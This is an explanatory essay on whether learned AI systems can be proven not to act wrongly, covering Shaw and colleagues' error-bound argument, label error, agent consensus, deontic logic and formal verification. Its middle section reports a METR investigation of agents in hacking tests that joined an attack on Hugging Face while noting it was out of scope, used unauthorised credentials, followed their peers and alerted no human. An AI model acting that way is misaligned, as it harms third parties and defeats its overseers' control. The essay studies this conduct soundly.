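# Can a learned AI system be proven not to act wrongly, and what standard of proof should it meet?

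## Where the question comes from and the argument that answers it

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral limits into how a computer system makes decisions. Its researchers long did this by writing the limits down as rules. Many AI systems now get their behaviour from fitting a model to examples, and nobody writes out the rules they end up following. These learned systems drive cars and suggest diagnoses, so people have reason to want to know beforehand that they will not act wrongly. A learned system contains only numbers, often billions of them, rather than written rules that an inspector could read, and it is not obvious what a proof about those numbers would look like or how strong it would have to be.

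Francesca Rossi asked in *Moral Preferences*, the slides of a 2016 talk, how anyone could prove that nothing wrong will ever happen. Nolan Shaw, Andreas Stöckel, Ryan Orr, Thomas Lidbetter and Robin Cohen, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave a qualified answer in their 2018 paper *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*. They argued that nobody can prove this about a machine, and that nobody should demand it, since people don't meet that standard either. Mathematics does support the weaker claim that a system that learns from enough examples will act morally in all but a small share of cases.

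### Learning from examples and writing rules

Any system that decides what to do has a decision function, a mapping from the situation it faces to the action it takes. Shaw and colleagues write this function as f : C → A. Here C contains every moral context the system might face, and A contains every action it could take. Their example, which they admit is somewhat contrived, is an epidemic. A context describes features of the disease, such as its mortality rate and contagiousness. The actions include giving people an unsafe vaccine and isolating patients. For each disease, the best strategy picks the action that leads to the fewest deaths.

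In the bottom-up approach, the system learns f from examples instead of having designers write it. The designers collect contexts, each paired with the action that human judges consider right, which is called the reference label. The system has one scoring function for each action and takes the action that scores highest. Suppose that for some disease isolation scores 0.4 and vaccination 0.7, but the judges chose isolation. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the scoring functions so that isolation scores higher than vaccination. It repeats this across the whole collection until the system's choices match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting function chooses an action for every context, including those no judge labelled. Its errors on new contexts make up the generalisation error. A proof of good behaviour must address these errors, because matching the labels perfectly does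 not establish how the system will act in other contexts.

What a system learns from labelled examples depends on who labels them and how. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving system that learns from crash dilemmas, and a codebook whose rules give each dilemma a utilitarian label and a Kantian one. The utilitarian label is the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian label, on the codebook's reading of Kant, is always to stay on course. A system that learned the utilitarian labels perfectly would swerve in some dilemmas where a system that learned the Kantian labels perfectly would stay on course, and each would score perfectly against its own labels. Adding more labelled examples doesn't remove this dependence. Delphi, the standard example of bottom-up moral learning in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), learned from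 1.7 million annotations and is tied to the judgements in them.

The top-down alternative is to write the rules. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) traces both methods to the 1940s and 1950s, when some researchers built programs that applied rules coded by experts and others built the first neural networks. It dates the dominance of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to about 2014. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) describe a top-down designer in machine ethics as one who chooses an existing moral theory and builds the agent to follow it.

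Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, describe what the implementation might look like. For an ethics of duties, they propose hard constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates. An action is permissible if it is one of several that satisfy all the constraints, obligatory if it is the only one, and impermissible if it violates any. For utilitarianism, they propose assigning costs to actions, and the machine chooses the action with the lowest total cost.

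The constraints are hard to write. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, point out that a machine told "don't kill" must first work out which of its movements would amount to killing in the circumstances. They add that strictly applying a rule sometimes leads to an outcome that nobody can accept, and that some cases will be ones the rule's writers did not foresee.

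Designers of a learned system don't have to write its rules, but learning has drawbacks. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) write that data-driven systems are highly accurate but explain their decisions poorly and may miss norms that the data do not contain. They say rule-based systems can explain their choices but scale and adapt poorly. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports similar criticisms of both approaches, and notes that critics have found some hybrids as rigid as rule-based systems and as opaque as learned ones.

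### Moral preferences and Rossi's question

Rossi came to machine ethics from the study of preferences. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, when she gave the talk she was a professor at the University of Padova, a research scientist at IBM and president of IJCAI, which runs one of the main AI conferences. The programme for the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, dates the talk to 27 May 2016. Shaw and colleagues answer a workshop paper by Rossi that appeared that year under the same title as the talk.

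Rossi started from the observation that an ethical theory ranks actions from better to worse, just as a person's preferences rank options. The tools that computer scientists already had for preferences might therefore work for ethical theories too. She illustrates one of these tools, the CP-net, or conditional preference network. In her example, a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish but red wine with meat, and peaches to strawberries. From these statements, a program can work out how the eight possible dinners compare. Fish with white wine and peaches comes first, but some pairs stay unranked. For example, the statements don't determine whether fish with red wine and peaches is better than fish with white wine and strawberries. Rossi defines an ethical theory in the same terms, as a function from a context to a partial order over actions. The order is "partial" because some actions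 may be incomparable, as some dinners are.

Moral preferences result from merging the two orderings. The moral ordering has priority, and ordinary preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. Rossi's example is a butler robot that should prepare dinner but should not cook the cat if the fridge is empty. Suppose its options are to cook the cat, order a delivery or serve nothing. The household's ordinary preferences might rank any hot meal above no meal, so on a night without deliveries they would favor cooking the cat. The moral ordering ranks cooking the cat below the other two options, which it ranks equally. In the merged ordering, cooking the cat therefore comes last however hungry the household is, and the household's preferences decide only between ordering a delivery and serving nothing.

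Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the same story in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, but in his version the robot fails to understand the balance between nutritional and sentimental value. If the two are weighed against each other, enough hunger could in principle justify serving the cat, whereas under Rossi's ordering no amount of hunger could.

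Rossi's later work relaxes the priority somewhat. Rossi and Mattei (2019), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe a method that measures the distance between a CP-net of preferences and a CP-net of ethical priorities. If the two are close enough, the agent follows its preferences alone. Otherwise, it works down its preference ordering until it reaches a decision that a second threshold marks as an acceptable compromise, so the method can allow a small enough moral fault. They also describe a method that learns the ethical boundary from examples. A parent marks which films the children may and may not watch. The system learns one policy from these marks and another from viewers' ratings, and a parameter sets how far the parent's policy overrides the ratings policy.

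All of this assumes that someone can supply the moral ordering, which Rossi doubted in 2016. She writes in her slides that finding out people's preferences is already very difficult, and that finding out their moral ordering seems even harder. Written rules work only in very narrow domains, and learning from human behaviour could miss basic ethical principles. A butler for ordinary homes does not work in a narrow domain, so its designers will probably have to rely on learning for at least part of the ordering.

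Machine learning approaches are opaque, she writes, and assure neither correctness nor optimality. She then asks, "How to prove that nothing wrong will ever happen?" She also asks how learned systems could explain themselves, whether existing techniques for verifying software are enough, and whether one could derive from a learned system a decision tree (a chain of simple tests that a person can follow) that is faithful to its behaviour.

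Explanation and proof appear here under one heading, but they are separate demands. A system could explain each of its choices and still choose badly, and an opaque system could in principle never err. Rossi cared about both. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Great Innovative Idea* (April 2016), she listed explanation for opaque learned systems among her research interests, and Loreggia and colleagues worry that a learned ethics module may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another. Others also wanted proof. Russell spoke on the same day as Rossi about "provably beneficial systems", and an interview in Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), had already presented AI "provably aligned" with human values as his goal for the field. Rossi's version is unusually strict, because the words "nothing" and "ever" in the question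 make a single wrong act anywhere a failure. Her reason is that people will not trust a system to act autonomously unless it behaves ethically.

### The argument of Shaw and colleagues

The Waterloo paper addresses the question for learned systems specifically. Its argument reduces to six premises, the third of which follows from the second.

1. One can prove an action moral only relative to a stated ethical framework. Kant's theory and John Stuart Mill's disagree about many imaginable cases, so there is no measure by which to judge every action. There are cases on which the theories agree, but these may be narrow, and a proof therefore needs both a named framework and a constrained application.
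2. A machine need not meet any standard that people may fail to meet. Humans have only themselves as examples of autonomous moral agents. As with self-driving cars, what matters is that the machine does at least as well as a person.
3. So a machine owes nobody infallibility, and its makers owe nobody a proof of how it learned its morals. Shaw and colleagues draw two further concessions from the same source: the machine gets time to learn the values of its society before it has to behave acceptably, and it is enough if a population of machines largely keeps to those values, even if some individual machines do not.
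4. With enough examples, learning theory bounds the machine's error. A theorem gives the number of examples that suffices for a chosen error rate and a chosen confidence, provided that the true decision function belongs to a known family for which a suitable learning method exists.
5. Agents that learn from one another's actions converge on a shared decision function, or on several where trust between groups is low.
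6. A check on logical rules extracted from the model catches contradictions among the machine's principles, and the machine must then change or drop one of them.

The argument depends on changing the question. Rossi asked for a proof that nothing wrong will ever happen. Shaw and colleagues ask whether one can prove, at least in theory, that an agent will learn to act morally "within certain error boundaries", and they answer yes. Premises 2 and 3 justify the change. A reader who rejects premise 2 can accept all the mathematics behind premise 4 and still hold that Rossi's question is unanswered. The mathematics is the least disputable part of the paper, but it supports less of the conclusion than the word "provably" in the title suggests.

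If Premise 1 is right and no set of moral rules holds under every framework, the designers cannot simply write down the right rules and test for them. Shaw and colleagues instead name four qualities that a moral machine should have whatever rules it learns. Robustness means that the machine can adopt the morals of any society and change them when it moves to another. Consistency means that its principles do not contradict one another. Universality, which they borrow from Kant, means that its principles can apply to all members of its society. Simplicity means that it uses as few firm principles as possible, to avoid accumulating restrictive and arbitrary ones. All four concern the form of a morality and leave its content to the society that supplies the examples.

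Premises 5 and 6 are partly a fallback. Shaw and colleagues concede that a real system may not satisfy the conditions of premise 4, so they offer convergence and the contradiction check as other ways to evaluate what it has learned. Both are also part of the design they propose. Designers first train a model offline and check it by hand. After release, the machine keeps learning from the actions it observes, giving more weight to agents it trusts, but an updated model replaces the old one only after passing the contradiction check and a simulation with many agents. The error bound applies to the offline stage, and Shaw and colleagues do not extend it to the later versions, which are the ones people would encounter.

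### What the paper leaves undone

The paper contains no dataset of moral judgements, no implementation and no experiment on a moral task. Its one demonstration uses a synthetic flat map with coloured regions, where each colour stands for an action. Two learning methods receive the same sample points, and both reproduce all of them correctly. The method whose built-in assumption fits the way the map was generated draws better borders between the points. This illustrates the condition attached to premise 4, but the regions have no moral content, and on a real moral problem nobody can look at the true map to see which assumption fits. Shaw and colleagues leave three next steps: ways of measuring morally relevant factors to build a training set, a working prototype of the contradiction check, and a system of many agents to verify that convergence happens.

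They also concede that finding the right model and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. This seriously weakens their case, because the difficulty of writing rules was a main reason for turning to learning. Their remaining argument for learning is its flexibility. Hard-coded values, they say, do not adapt to a new society and may carry the bias of the developer who wrote them.

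The kind of system the argument is about has also changed since 2018. Shaw and colleagues considered a classifier that maps a described context to one action from a fixed list. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) already discussed morality models that accept arbitrary text. Today the systems at issue are mostly language models that act through tools, running programs and sending messages over many steps. For these systems, the set of contexts C includes anything a person can type and the set of actions A includes any sequence of tool calls, so nobody can list either set, and a wrong act may consist of steps that each look harmless.

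## What counts as a wrong action when morality is learned from examples

A theorem that limits how often a system acts wrongly needs a definition of a wrong action, and people use "wrong" in at least four ways. An action can be wrong because it violates an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, or because it breaks a rule, such as a law or a company's policy. It can also be wrong because most of the people who labelled the training examples rejected it, or because experts reject it, as when a hospital's ethics committee turns down a treatment plan. These standards often agree but sometimes conflict.

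### One photograph, four verdicts

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a moderation program that must decide whether to censor a social media post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The picture shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. It is historically important and in the public domain, and its subject, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is still alive. Several norms apply at once. Content that resembles child pornography should be removed, historically significant material should stay, and a moderator should remove content only for a compelling moral reason.

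Suppose the platform's rule book bans every picture of a naked child, so leaving the post up is wrong under its rules. A utilitarian would weigh what the public learns from the picture against the distress of viewers and the harm to its subject, and might well conclude that removing it is wrong. Suppose also that 70 of 100 labellers, who see the picture without a caption, would take it down, while a panel of historians would leave it up. A program that removes the post then acts rightly according to the rule book and most labellers, but wrongly according to the historians and perhaps the utilitarian.

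Each of these standards can also support more than one verdict. Someone whose ethical theory starts from consent might want the picture removed until its subject agrees to its use. The labellers might vote differently if they saw a caption. Child protection specialists are experts too, and they might overrule the historians.

Shaw and colleagues switch between these meanings. When they discuss what can be proven, they tie wrongness to an ethical theory. For their error bound, they count departures from a set of examples that they describe simply as morally optimal. After release, the agent's standard is the conduct of the society around it. Of the four standards, they reject only the expert one. In response to a proposal that a consensus of ethicists should decide what is acceptable for a machine, they say that agents which learn from those they trust should match society's values without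 a prescribed code. A bound on one kind of wrongness does not apply to the others. If the labels follow the majority, a program that always matches the labels will still act wrongly by the utilitarian's standard every time it is given this photograph.

### Whether a proof needs an ethical framework

The first premise of the Waterloo argument was that one can prove an action moral only relative to a stated framework. It contains a claim about proof and a claim about morality. The claim about proof is hard to dispute, because somebody has to define "moral" before anyone can prove a statement that uses the word. This would be true even if everyone accepted the same morality.

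Shaw and colleagues claim that no moral verdict holds under every framework, but the conflicts they cite between Kant and Mill are not enough to support this. Two theories can conflict in many cases and agree in many others, and a conflict does not show that both are wrong.

A critic can reply that all serious moral theories condemn many of the same acts. Poisoning a town's water for amusement causes enormous suffering for almost no benefit, so a utilitarian condemns it. A Kantian also condemns it, because it uses the townspeople merely as a means. Designers could list such acts and try to prove that a system never does any of them. The proof would still show only that the system avoids the listed acts, but Kantians and utilitarians could both accept it without first settling their dispute.

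Shaw and colleagues accept much of this, saying in a footnote that they deny only fine-grained moral laws, not all moral objectivity. They add that conflicts multiply as a system is applied more generally, which limits the extent of the agreement.

The point about scope holds, and the list of actions that every moral theory condemns has other weaknesses. Adding a theory can only shorten it. "Killing an innocent person" would have to be removed, because a utilitarian would permit it when it saves enough others. Killing without such a justification would stay on the list, so the machine would have to recognise justifications. Forbidding whatever any theory condemns instead can leave no permissible option. In an epidemic, a Kantian might condemn giving people an unsafe vaccine, while a utilitarian might condemn withholding it.

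A list of actions that different moral theories agree are wrong may be short, but it would still cover much of what people fear from AI systems. Kant and Mill, for example, would both condemn an agent that breaks into a company's servers to cheat on a test.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three steps. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and compares the options on them. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into classes such as permissible and impermissible. In moral decision, it picks an option and carries it out. For the photograph, evaluation might give removal 3 points and leaving the post up 4. If any positive score is enough for an option to be permissible, both options are permissible and the machine favours leaving the post up. If an option needs at least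 4 points, the same scores make removal impermissible.

A machine can act wrongly because of an error at any step, or before it reaches a moral question. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by a self-driving vehicle while walking her bicycle in the street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Before hitting her, the vehicle apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another kind of object. Hitting her was wrong by any of the four standards, but the error was in recognising a pedestrian rather than in judging whether it is permissible to hit one.

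In July 2026, AI agents described an act as out of bounds and then did it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises, some of them impossible by mistake. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. Most seem to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

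Many of these agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but also that its peers were doing it and that the task was impossible, and concluded, "We should continue." METR saw no case where an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of its task.

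Ethical concerns sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the plan. METR found that such restraint was rare, and no agent in its transcripts tried to alert a human.

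"Out of scope" means that the act exceeds what the assignment allows. An agent could write that without judging the act immoral. Some agents raised the ethical question separately, but they too usually carried on.

The evidence is better on whether this happened than on how often. To check whether agents understood that their conduct was unintended, METR ran automated classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on AI models to read the material. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article also reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain what caused its behaviour.

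To limit wrong actions, a proof must limit both how often the system misjudges and how often it acts against its own judgement. If a system misjudges at most 2% of cases and acts against its judgement in at most 5%, it acts wrongly in at most 7%. Comparing a machine's moral answers with people's can help establish the 2% limit but not the 5% limit. Shaw and colleagues avoid this problem in theory, because their decision function goes straight from a situation to an action. A language model that can answer moral questions and also run programs both judges and acts, so good answers do not show that it will act rightly.

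An action can cause harm without being wrong. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later emerges. Given what was known then, the help was harmless. If judges can label an act after seeing its outcome, they can call almost any harm a failure of the system, so they need to set the standard beforehand.

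### What reference labels measure

Setting the standard in advance usually means collecting labels. The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about unavoidable crashes, asked players to choose between two outcomes, such as sparing passengers or sparing pedestrians. It had gathered nearly 40 million data points when its organisers published the results. Players tended to favour humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. One organiser said the purpose was purely descriptive, but he and two others went on to propose a voting system that would use people's aggregated opinions to automate such decisions.

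LaCroix objects that judging a machine's choices against survey answers treats those answers as a proxy for moral facts. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and here the metric is the distance between the machine's choices and the average answer of the participants, who were mostly people with easy access to the internet. The same objection applies to Delphi, which was trained on moral annotations. A high score on annotations it had not seen would show that it agrees with annotators.

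LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. They want researchers to talk about values instead, and to say whose values they mean. Their general conclusion is too strong. Agreement with annotators is evidence about ethics if annotators are usually right, and they probably are about acts that every serious theory condemns. But the objection does show that an agreement score can't be treated as an error rate without an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

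Suppose a system departs from the labels in 2% of cases and the labels depart from the truth in 10%. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 have a wrong label and the system departs from the label in 20. At best, all 20 departures correct a wrong label, and the system acts wrongly in 80 cases. At worst, all 20 fall on correctly labelled cases, and it acts wrongly in 120. With a system error of a against the labels and a label error of b, the true error e satisfies

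|a − b| ≤ e ≤ a + b,

which here gives a range from 8% to 12%. If there are only two possible actions and the departures are unrelated to the label errors, the true error is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%.

More examples with the same kind of mistakes can push the 2% towards zero, but the true error then settles at 10%. A morally perfect system would disagree with the labels in 10% of cases, so it would score worse than a system that copied every mistake.

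The 10% was not measured on moral labels. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an audit of widely used machine learning datasets, including the image collection ImageNet, which found that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and up to 10% in some datasets. If 3.3% of the moral labels were wrong instead of 10%, the true error would be between 1.3% and 5.3%. An auditor can find a wrong image label by looking at the picture again, but there is no such check for a contested moral case, so both the label error and the range for the true error are unknown.

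Disagreement among labellers is a different problem from error, because it arises even if the majority is right by definition. Suppose 55% of a population would remove the photograph and 45% would leave it up, and the designers ask five people at random. The chance that most of the five favour removal is only about 59%, so the label would contradict the majority view in about four such cases out of ten. Asking more people helps, but LaCroix notes that individual views on these dilemmas may be highly volatile over time, so a label can go out of date without anyone having made a mistake.

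How designers combine the answers also matters. Suppose 40 of 100 people would remove the photograph, 35 would leave it up, and 25 would leave it up behind a warning. If the most popular answer wins, the photograph is removed, even though 60 people wanted to keep it in some form, but it stays up if the designers first ask whether to keep it at all. Baum and Slavkovik argue for similar reasons that collecting opinions only moves the moral choice to deciding whose opinions count, how to elicit them and how to combine them.

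### Agreement among agents as a substitute for truth

One of the fallbacks that Shaw and colleagues offer is convergence. They worry that a single agent moving through a society would keep adapting to whichever subgroup it was in. Many agents that learn from one another should instead settle on a shared morality. The equation they borrow from research on networks of cooperating machines is

dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

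where xᵢ is agent i's current position, αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j, and the sum runs over the agents it is in contact with. Each agent moves towards the others, and moves faster the further away they are.

In an example with three agents, x is how strongly each approves of removing the photograph, from 0 to 1. Two start at 0.9 and one at 0.2, and all weights equal 1. The two agents at 0.9 don't affect each other, but the third initially pulls each of them down at a rate of 0.7. Together, they pull the third up at a rate of 1.4. These changes cancel out, so the average stays at (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.67, and the agents stop changing when all three reach that value.

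The equation does not include the right value. If that value is 0.2, the one agent that started there has moved away from it by the end. If an agent removes the photograph whenever its approval exceeds 0.5, the one agent that would have left it up at the start would remove it at the end. Averaging helps when agents make independent mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. But agents trained on the same labels are likely to share mistakes, which averaging does not remove. In METR's account, an agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue, which illustrates the danger of treating what others do as a sample of what is right.

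Equal weights are not part of the proposal. Shaw and colleagues let each agent adjust its trust by Bayes' rule:

P(M | a) = P(a | M)P(M) / [P(a | M)P(M) + P(a | not M)P(not M)].

Here M means that the observed agent is acting morally by the observer's current principles, and a is the observed action. Suppose an agent at 0.9 starts with a trust of 0.5 in the dissenter. It believes that a moral agent would leave the photograph up 10% of the time and an immoral one 60% of the time. When the dissenter leaves it up, the agent's trust falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14, and after a second such action it falls to about 0.03. The dissenter can reason the same way about the other two. Once the weights between the pair and the dissenter reach zero in both directions, they form closed groups, and neither can correct the other. If only the pair gives the dissenter zero weight, the dissenter moves all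 the way to the pair's position.

Shaw and colleagues see separate groups as an advantage, because societies with incompatible principles can each have machines that suit them. They cite simulations in which Bayesian trust produced either agreeing clusters or polarised ones. But each agent judges the others by the principles it already has, so a mistaken group will take a correction as evidence that the corrector is immoral.

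Their guarantee of convergence also depends on being able to subtract one agent's morality from another's. Where such subtraction makes no sense, they propose that each agent broadcast its actions and their contexts for the others to learn from. The theorem they cite covers the equation, but showing that it extends to this kind of learning would take further work.

### Consistency as a substitute for truth

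The other fallback is the contradiction check. The designers label each input of a neural network with an elementary statement, such as "this person is a stranger". They then assign each node the logical combination of those statements that best fits its behaviour. At each layer, a program tests whether all the resulting sentences can be true together. It would flag "A or B", "not A" and "not B", for example, because they cannot all be true.

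A rule set can pass this test and still be wicked. For example, a machine in a walled town might have two rules: protect every resident, and take food from any stranger, even a starving one, when a resident wants it. Nobody is both a resident and a stranger, so the rules never conflict. They also have the four qualities that Shaw and colleagues require: the machine could learn other rules elsewhere, its rules are consistent, every member of its society can follow them, and there are only two.

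Decent rules can fail the test. For example, "never lie" and "always save a life when you can" conflict when saving a life requires a lie. The agent must then give up or amend one of them, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the network is consistent, because the sentences only approximate the network, and Shaw and colleagues concede that checking them at every update is not computationally feasible. They reply that people also need to reconsider their principles only when they find an inconsistency.

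Their more general reply is that morals emerge from societies and have meaning only within the group that gives rise to them. On that view, there is no right value outside the group for the three agents to miss, and the town's machine is moral by the town's standards. They claim only stability relative to a society, and they expect machines trained on human data to settle somewhere within the space of human moral principles.

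The reply is coherent, but it makes the result much less reassuring. The space of human moral principles has included principles used to defend slavery, and the reply makes every reformer wrong until the reform succeeds. Machines may also influence the society whose principles set the standard. Shaw and colleagues allow some agents in the network to be human, and Großmann points out that AI systems may shift the values by which people later judge them. If the two agents at 0.9 are machines and the dissenter is a person, the person ends up at 0.67, and the machines then match a standard they helped to change.

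Shaw and colleagues do not deny all moral objectivity, so they could partly fix this problem within their own design. Designers could add a few fixed sentences to the contradiction check, forbidding acts that every serious moral theory condemns. If one of them were "never take food from the starving for a mere want," the check would flag the town's rules. But the designers would then be writing moral rules by hand and checking the system against a specification in logic, which is the top-down method that learning was supposed to replace.

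## Deductive proof that a system obeys written rules

A specification is a precise written statement of which actions a system must, may or must not take. A deductive proof shows that the system meets its specification in every case the stated assumptions cover, while a test shows only what the system did in the cases tried. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) argued in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that, because of this difference, we should demand proof from robots with power over human life. They proposed that such a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. People would choose the ethical code that the logic expresses.

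### A robot that acts only on proof

Under this proposal, a robot may not act until it has a proof, whereas a robot with a list of forbidden acts may do anything that isn't on the list.

In standard deontic logic, ○P means that P ought to be the case. P is permissible if it is not the case that the opposite of P ought to be. One of the axioms is

○P → ¬○¬P,

so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues use a richer logic that can also express who ought to do what, and who does it.

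One example is an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off so that five other people get her organs. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The robots' overseers have four candidate codes. Code O requires the second robot not to delay the painkiller, and code O* also requires the first robot to keep its patient alive. Code J requires the first robot to switch off life support, and code J* also requires the second robot to delay the painkiller.

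The overseers run an automated prover on each code to find out whether the best outcome follows from it. The best outcome follows from O*, which obliges one robot to keep the life support on and the other to deliver the painkiller. The robots meet their obligations, so both things happen, and a separate rule ranks that combination as the best. The derivation from O fails at the start because O contains nothing about life support. The overseers should therefore install O*.

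The proof assumes that the robots do what they are obliged to do. This is reasonable for a robot if the prover derives its every action, but it is in doubt for a learned system. The agents METR investigated, for example, wrote that an attack was out of scope and then joined it.

The logic can also produce contradictions once somebody has done wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. If he performs it, he ought to tell the patient that he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that. He doesn't perform it. This situation is ordinary, but in standard deontic logic it follows both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which contradicts the axiom above. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a robot that reasoned this way in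 such a case could prove any action permissible. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were still working to adapt and automate them.

If the prover can't settle a case, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work out the answer. This pause can itself do harm. For example, a robot waiting for a decision about a painkiller delays the patient's relief.

### Checking every choice an agent could make

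Sometimes every action available to an agent breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) dealt with this by having the agent rank its available plans under an ethical policy and take the least unethical one. They then used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach, to verify that the agent always chooses this way.

Suppose a drone with a failing engine has three places to land. Its policy has two principles: don't endanger people and, less important, don't damage property. Each landing might violate both principles, only the first, only the second, or neither, which makes four possibilities per landing and 4³ = 64 combinations. The model checker runs the drone's decision program on all 64. If the program ever picks a worse landing than it had to, such as one that endangers people when another would not, the checker reports that combination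 as a counterexample. If the checker finds no counterexamples, the proof is complete, because there are no other combinations.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) credits this work with showing that verification can prove an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. The policy defines "most ethical", but the agent relies on its own beliefs to judge what each plan would violate. A drone that wrongly believes a playground is empty may therefore land on it without breaking the verified property. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept this limit in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, writing that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can show "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

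### A verified layer around an unverified part

The 2016 system was hypothetical, and its designers wrote it in a special-purpose language. Bremner and colleagues built a real one. An ordinary controller proposes tasks for a small humanoid robot, such as walking to one of two objects. A separate ethical layer simulates each task, scores the predicted result on measures such as how close a human comes to danger, and compares the tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics. The laws serve only as a simple, familiar ethical code for testing. If every proposed task leaves the human too close to danger, the layer generates its own tasks, such as stepping into the human's path. It needs this ability because vetoing proposals can't prevent harm that comes from doing nothing.

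In the trials, a second robot played the human and walked towards an object that the experimenters designated as dangerous. The ethical robot intercepted the second robot and then went on to its own goal. It did so even when the "human" had ordered it to walk to the dangerous object, because Asimov's first law, which protects people from harm, outranks the second, which requires obedience.

Bremner and colleagues then ran a model checker on the part of the layer that chooses among tasks. With two tasks to choose from, checking each law took between 43 and 52 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about the comparisons, for instance that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Even then, checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours and covered about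 1.7 million states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two tasks.

The proof does not depend on where the tasks come from, so a learned planner could propose them, and the proof would still hold if some proposals were bad. This is probably the most practical way to combine learning with deductive proof, but it works only if the layer can compare a short list of options on a few measures. A language-model agent that can run any sequence of commands does not supply such a list.

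The proof also does not check whether the scores are accurate. In the trials, the simulated walking times were inaccurate, and in some runs the ethical robot reached the "human" from the side instead of meeting it on its path. An earlier attempt to verify a related robot produced probabilities very different from those in the experiments.

The rules can also be wrong. Drechsler and Plump describe a program that compares actions by properties with fixed priorities: 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program lies because the truth would endanger a life, so the rule against lying needs no written exception. But the program checks only whether an action violates a property, not how severely. Suppose one action endangers a single person and reveals a private address, while another endangers a hundred people and reveals nothing.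 Both violate the property of protecting life, so if they are otherwise alike, the program chooses the second action because it protects privacy. Drechsler and Plump call the scheme intentionally simple and mention quantitative risk as a possible extension. Without such an extension, the program could be correctly proven to follow its specification and still endanger the hundred people.

### What a proof about a neural network establishes

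Neural-network verifiers check the learned part of a system, which a rule layer leaves unexamined. The user supplies the network's weights, a range for each input and a claim about the output, and the verifier tries to prove the claim for every combination of inputs within those ranges.

Suppose a small network decides whether a car drives on. Its input x₁ is the strength of the signal that a pedestrian is ahead, and x₂ is the urgency of the journey, both between 0 and 1. It computes

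h = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁ + 0.5),

and the car drives on only if h − 0.1 is above 0. The designers want to prove that the car never drives on when x₁ is between 0.8 and 1, however urgent the journey.

Interval arithmetic does this by tracking the smallest and largest value that each part of the formula can take. The largest value of x₂ is 1, and that of −2x₁ is −1.6. The expression inside the brackets is therefore at most 1 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so h is 0. The output is therefore always −0.1, and the car never drives on. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

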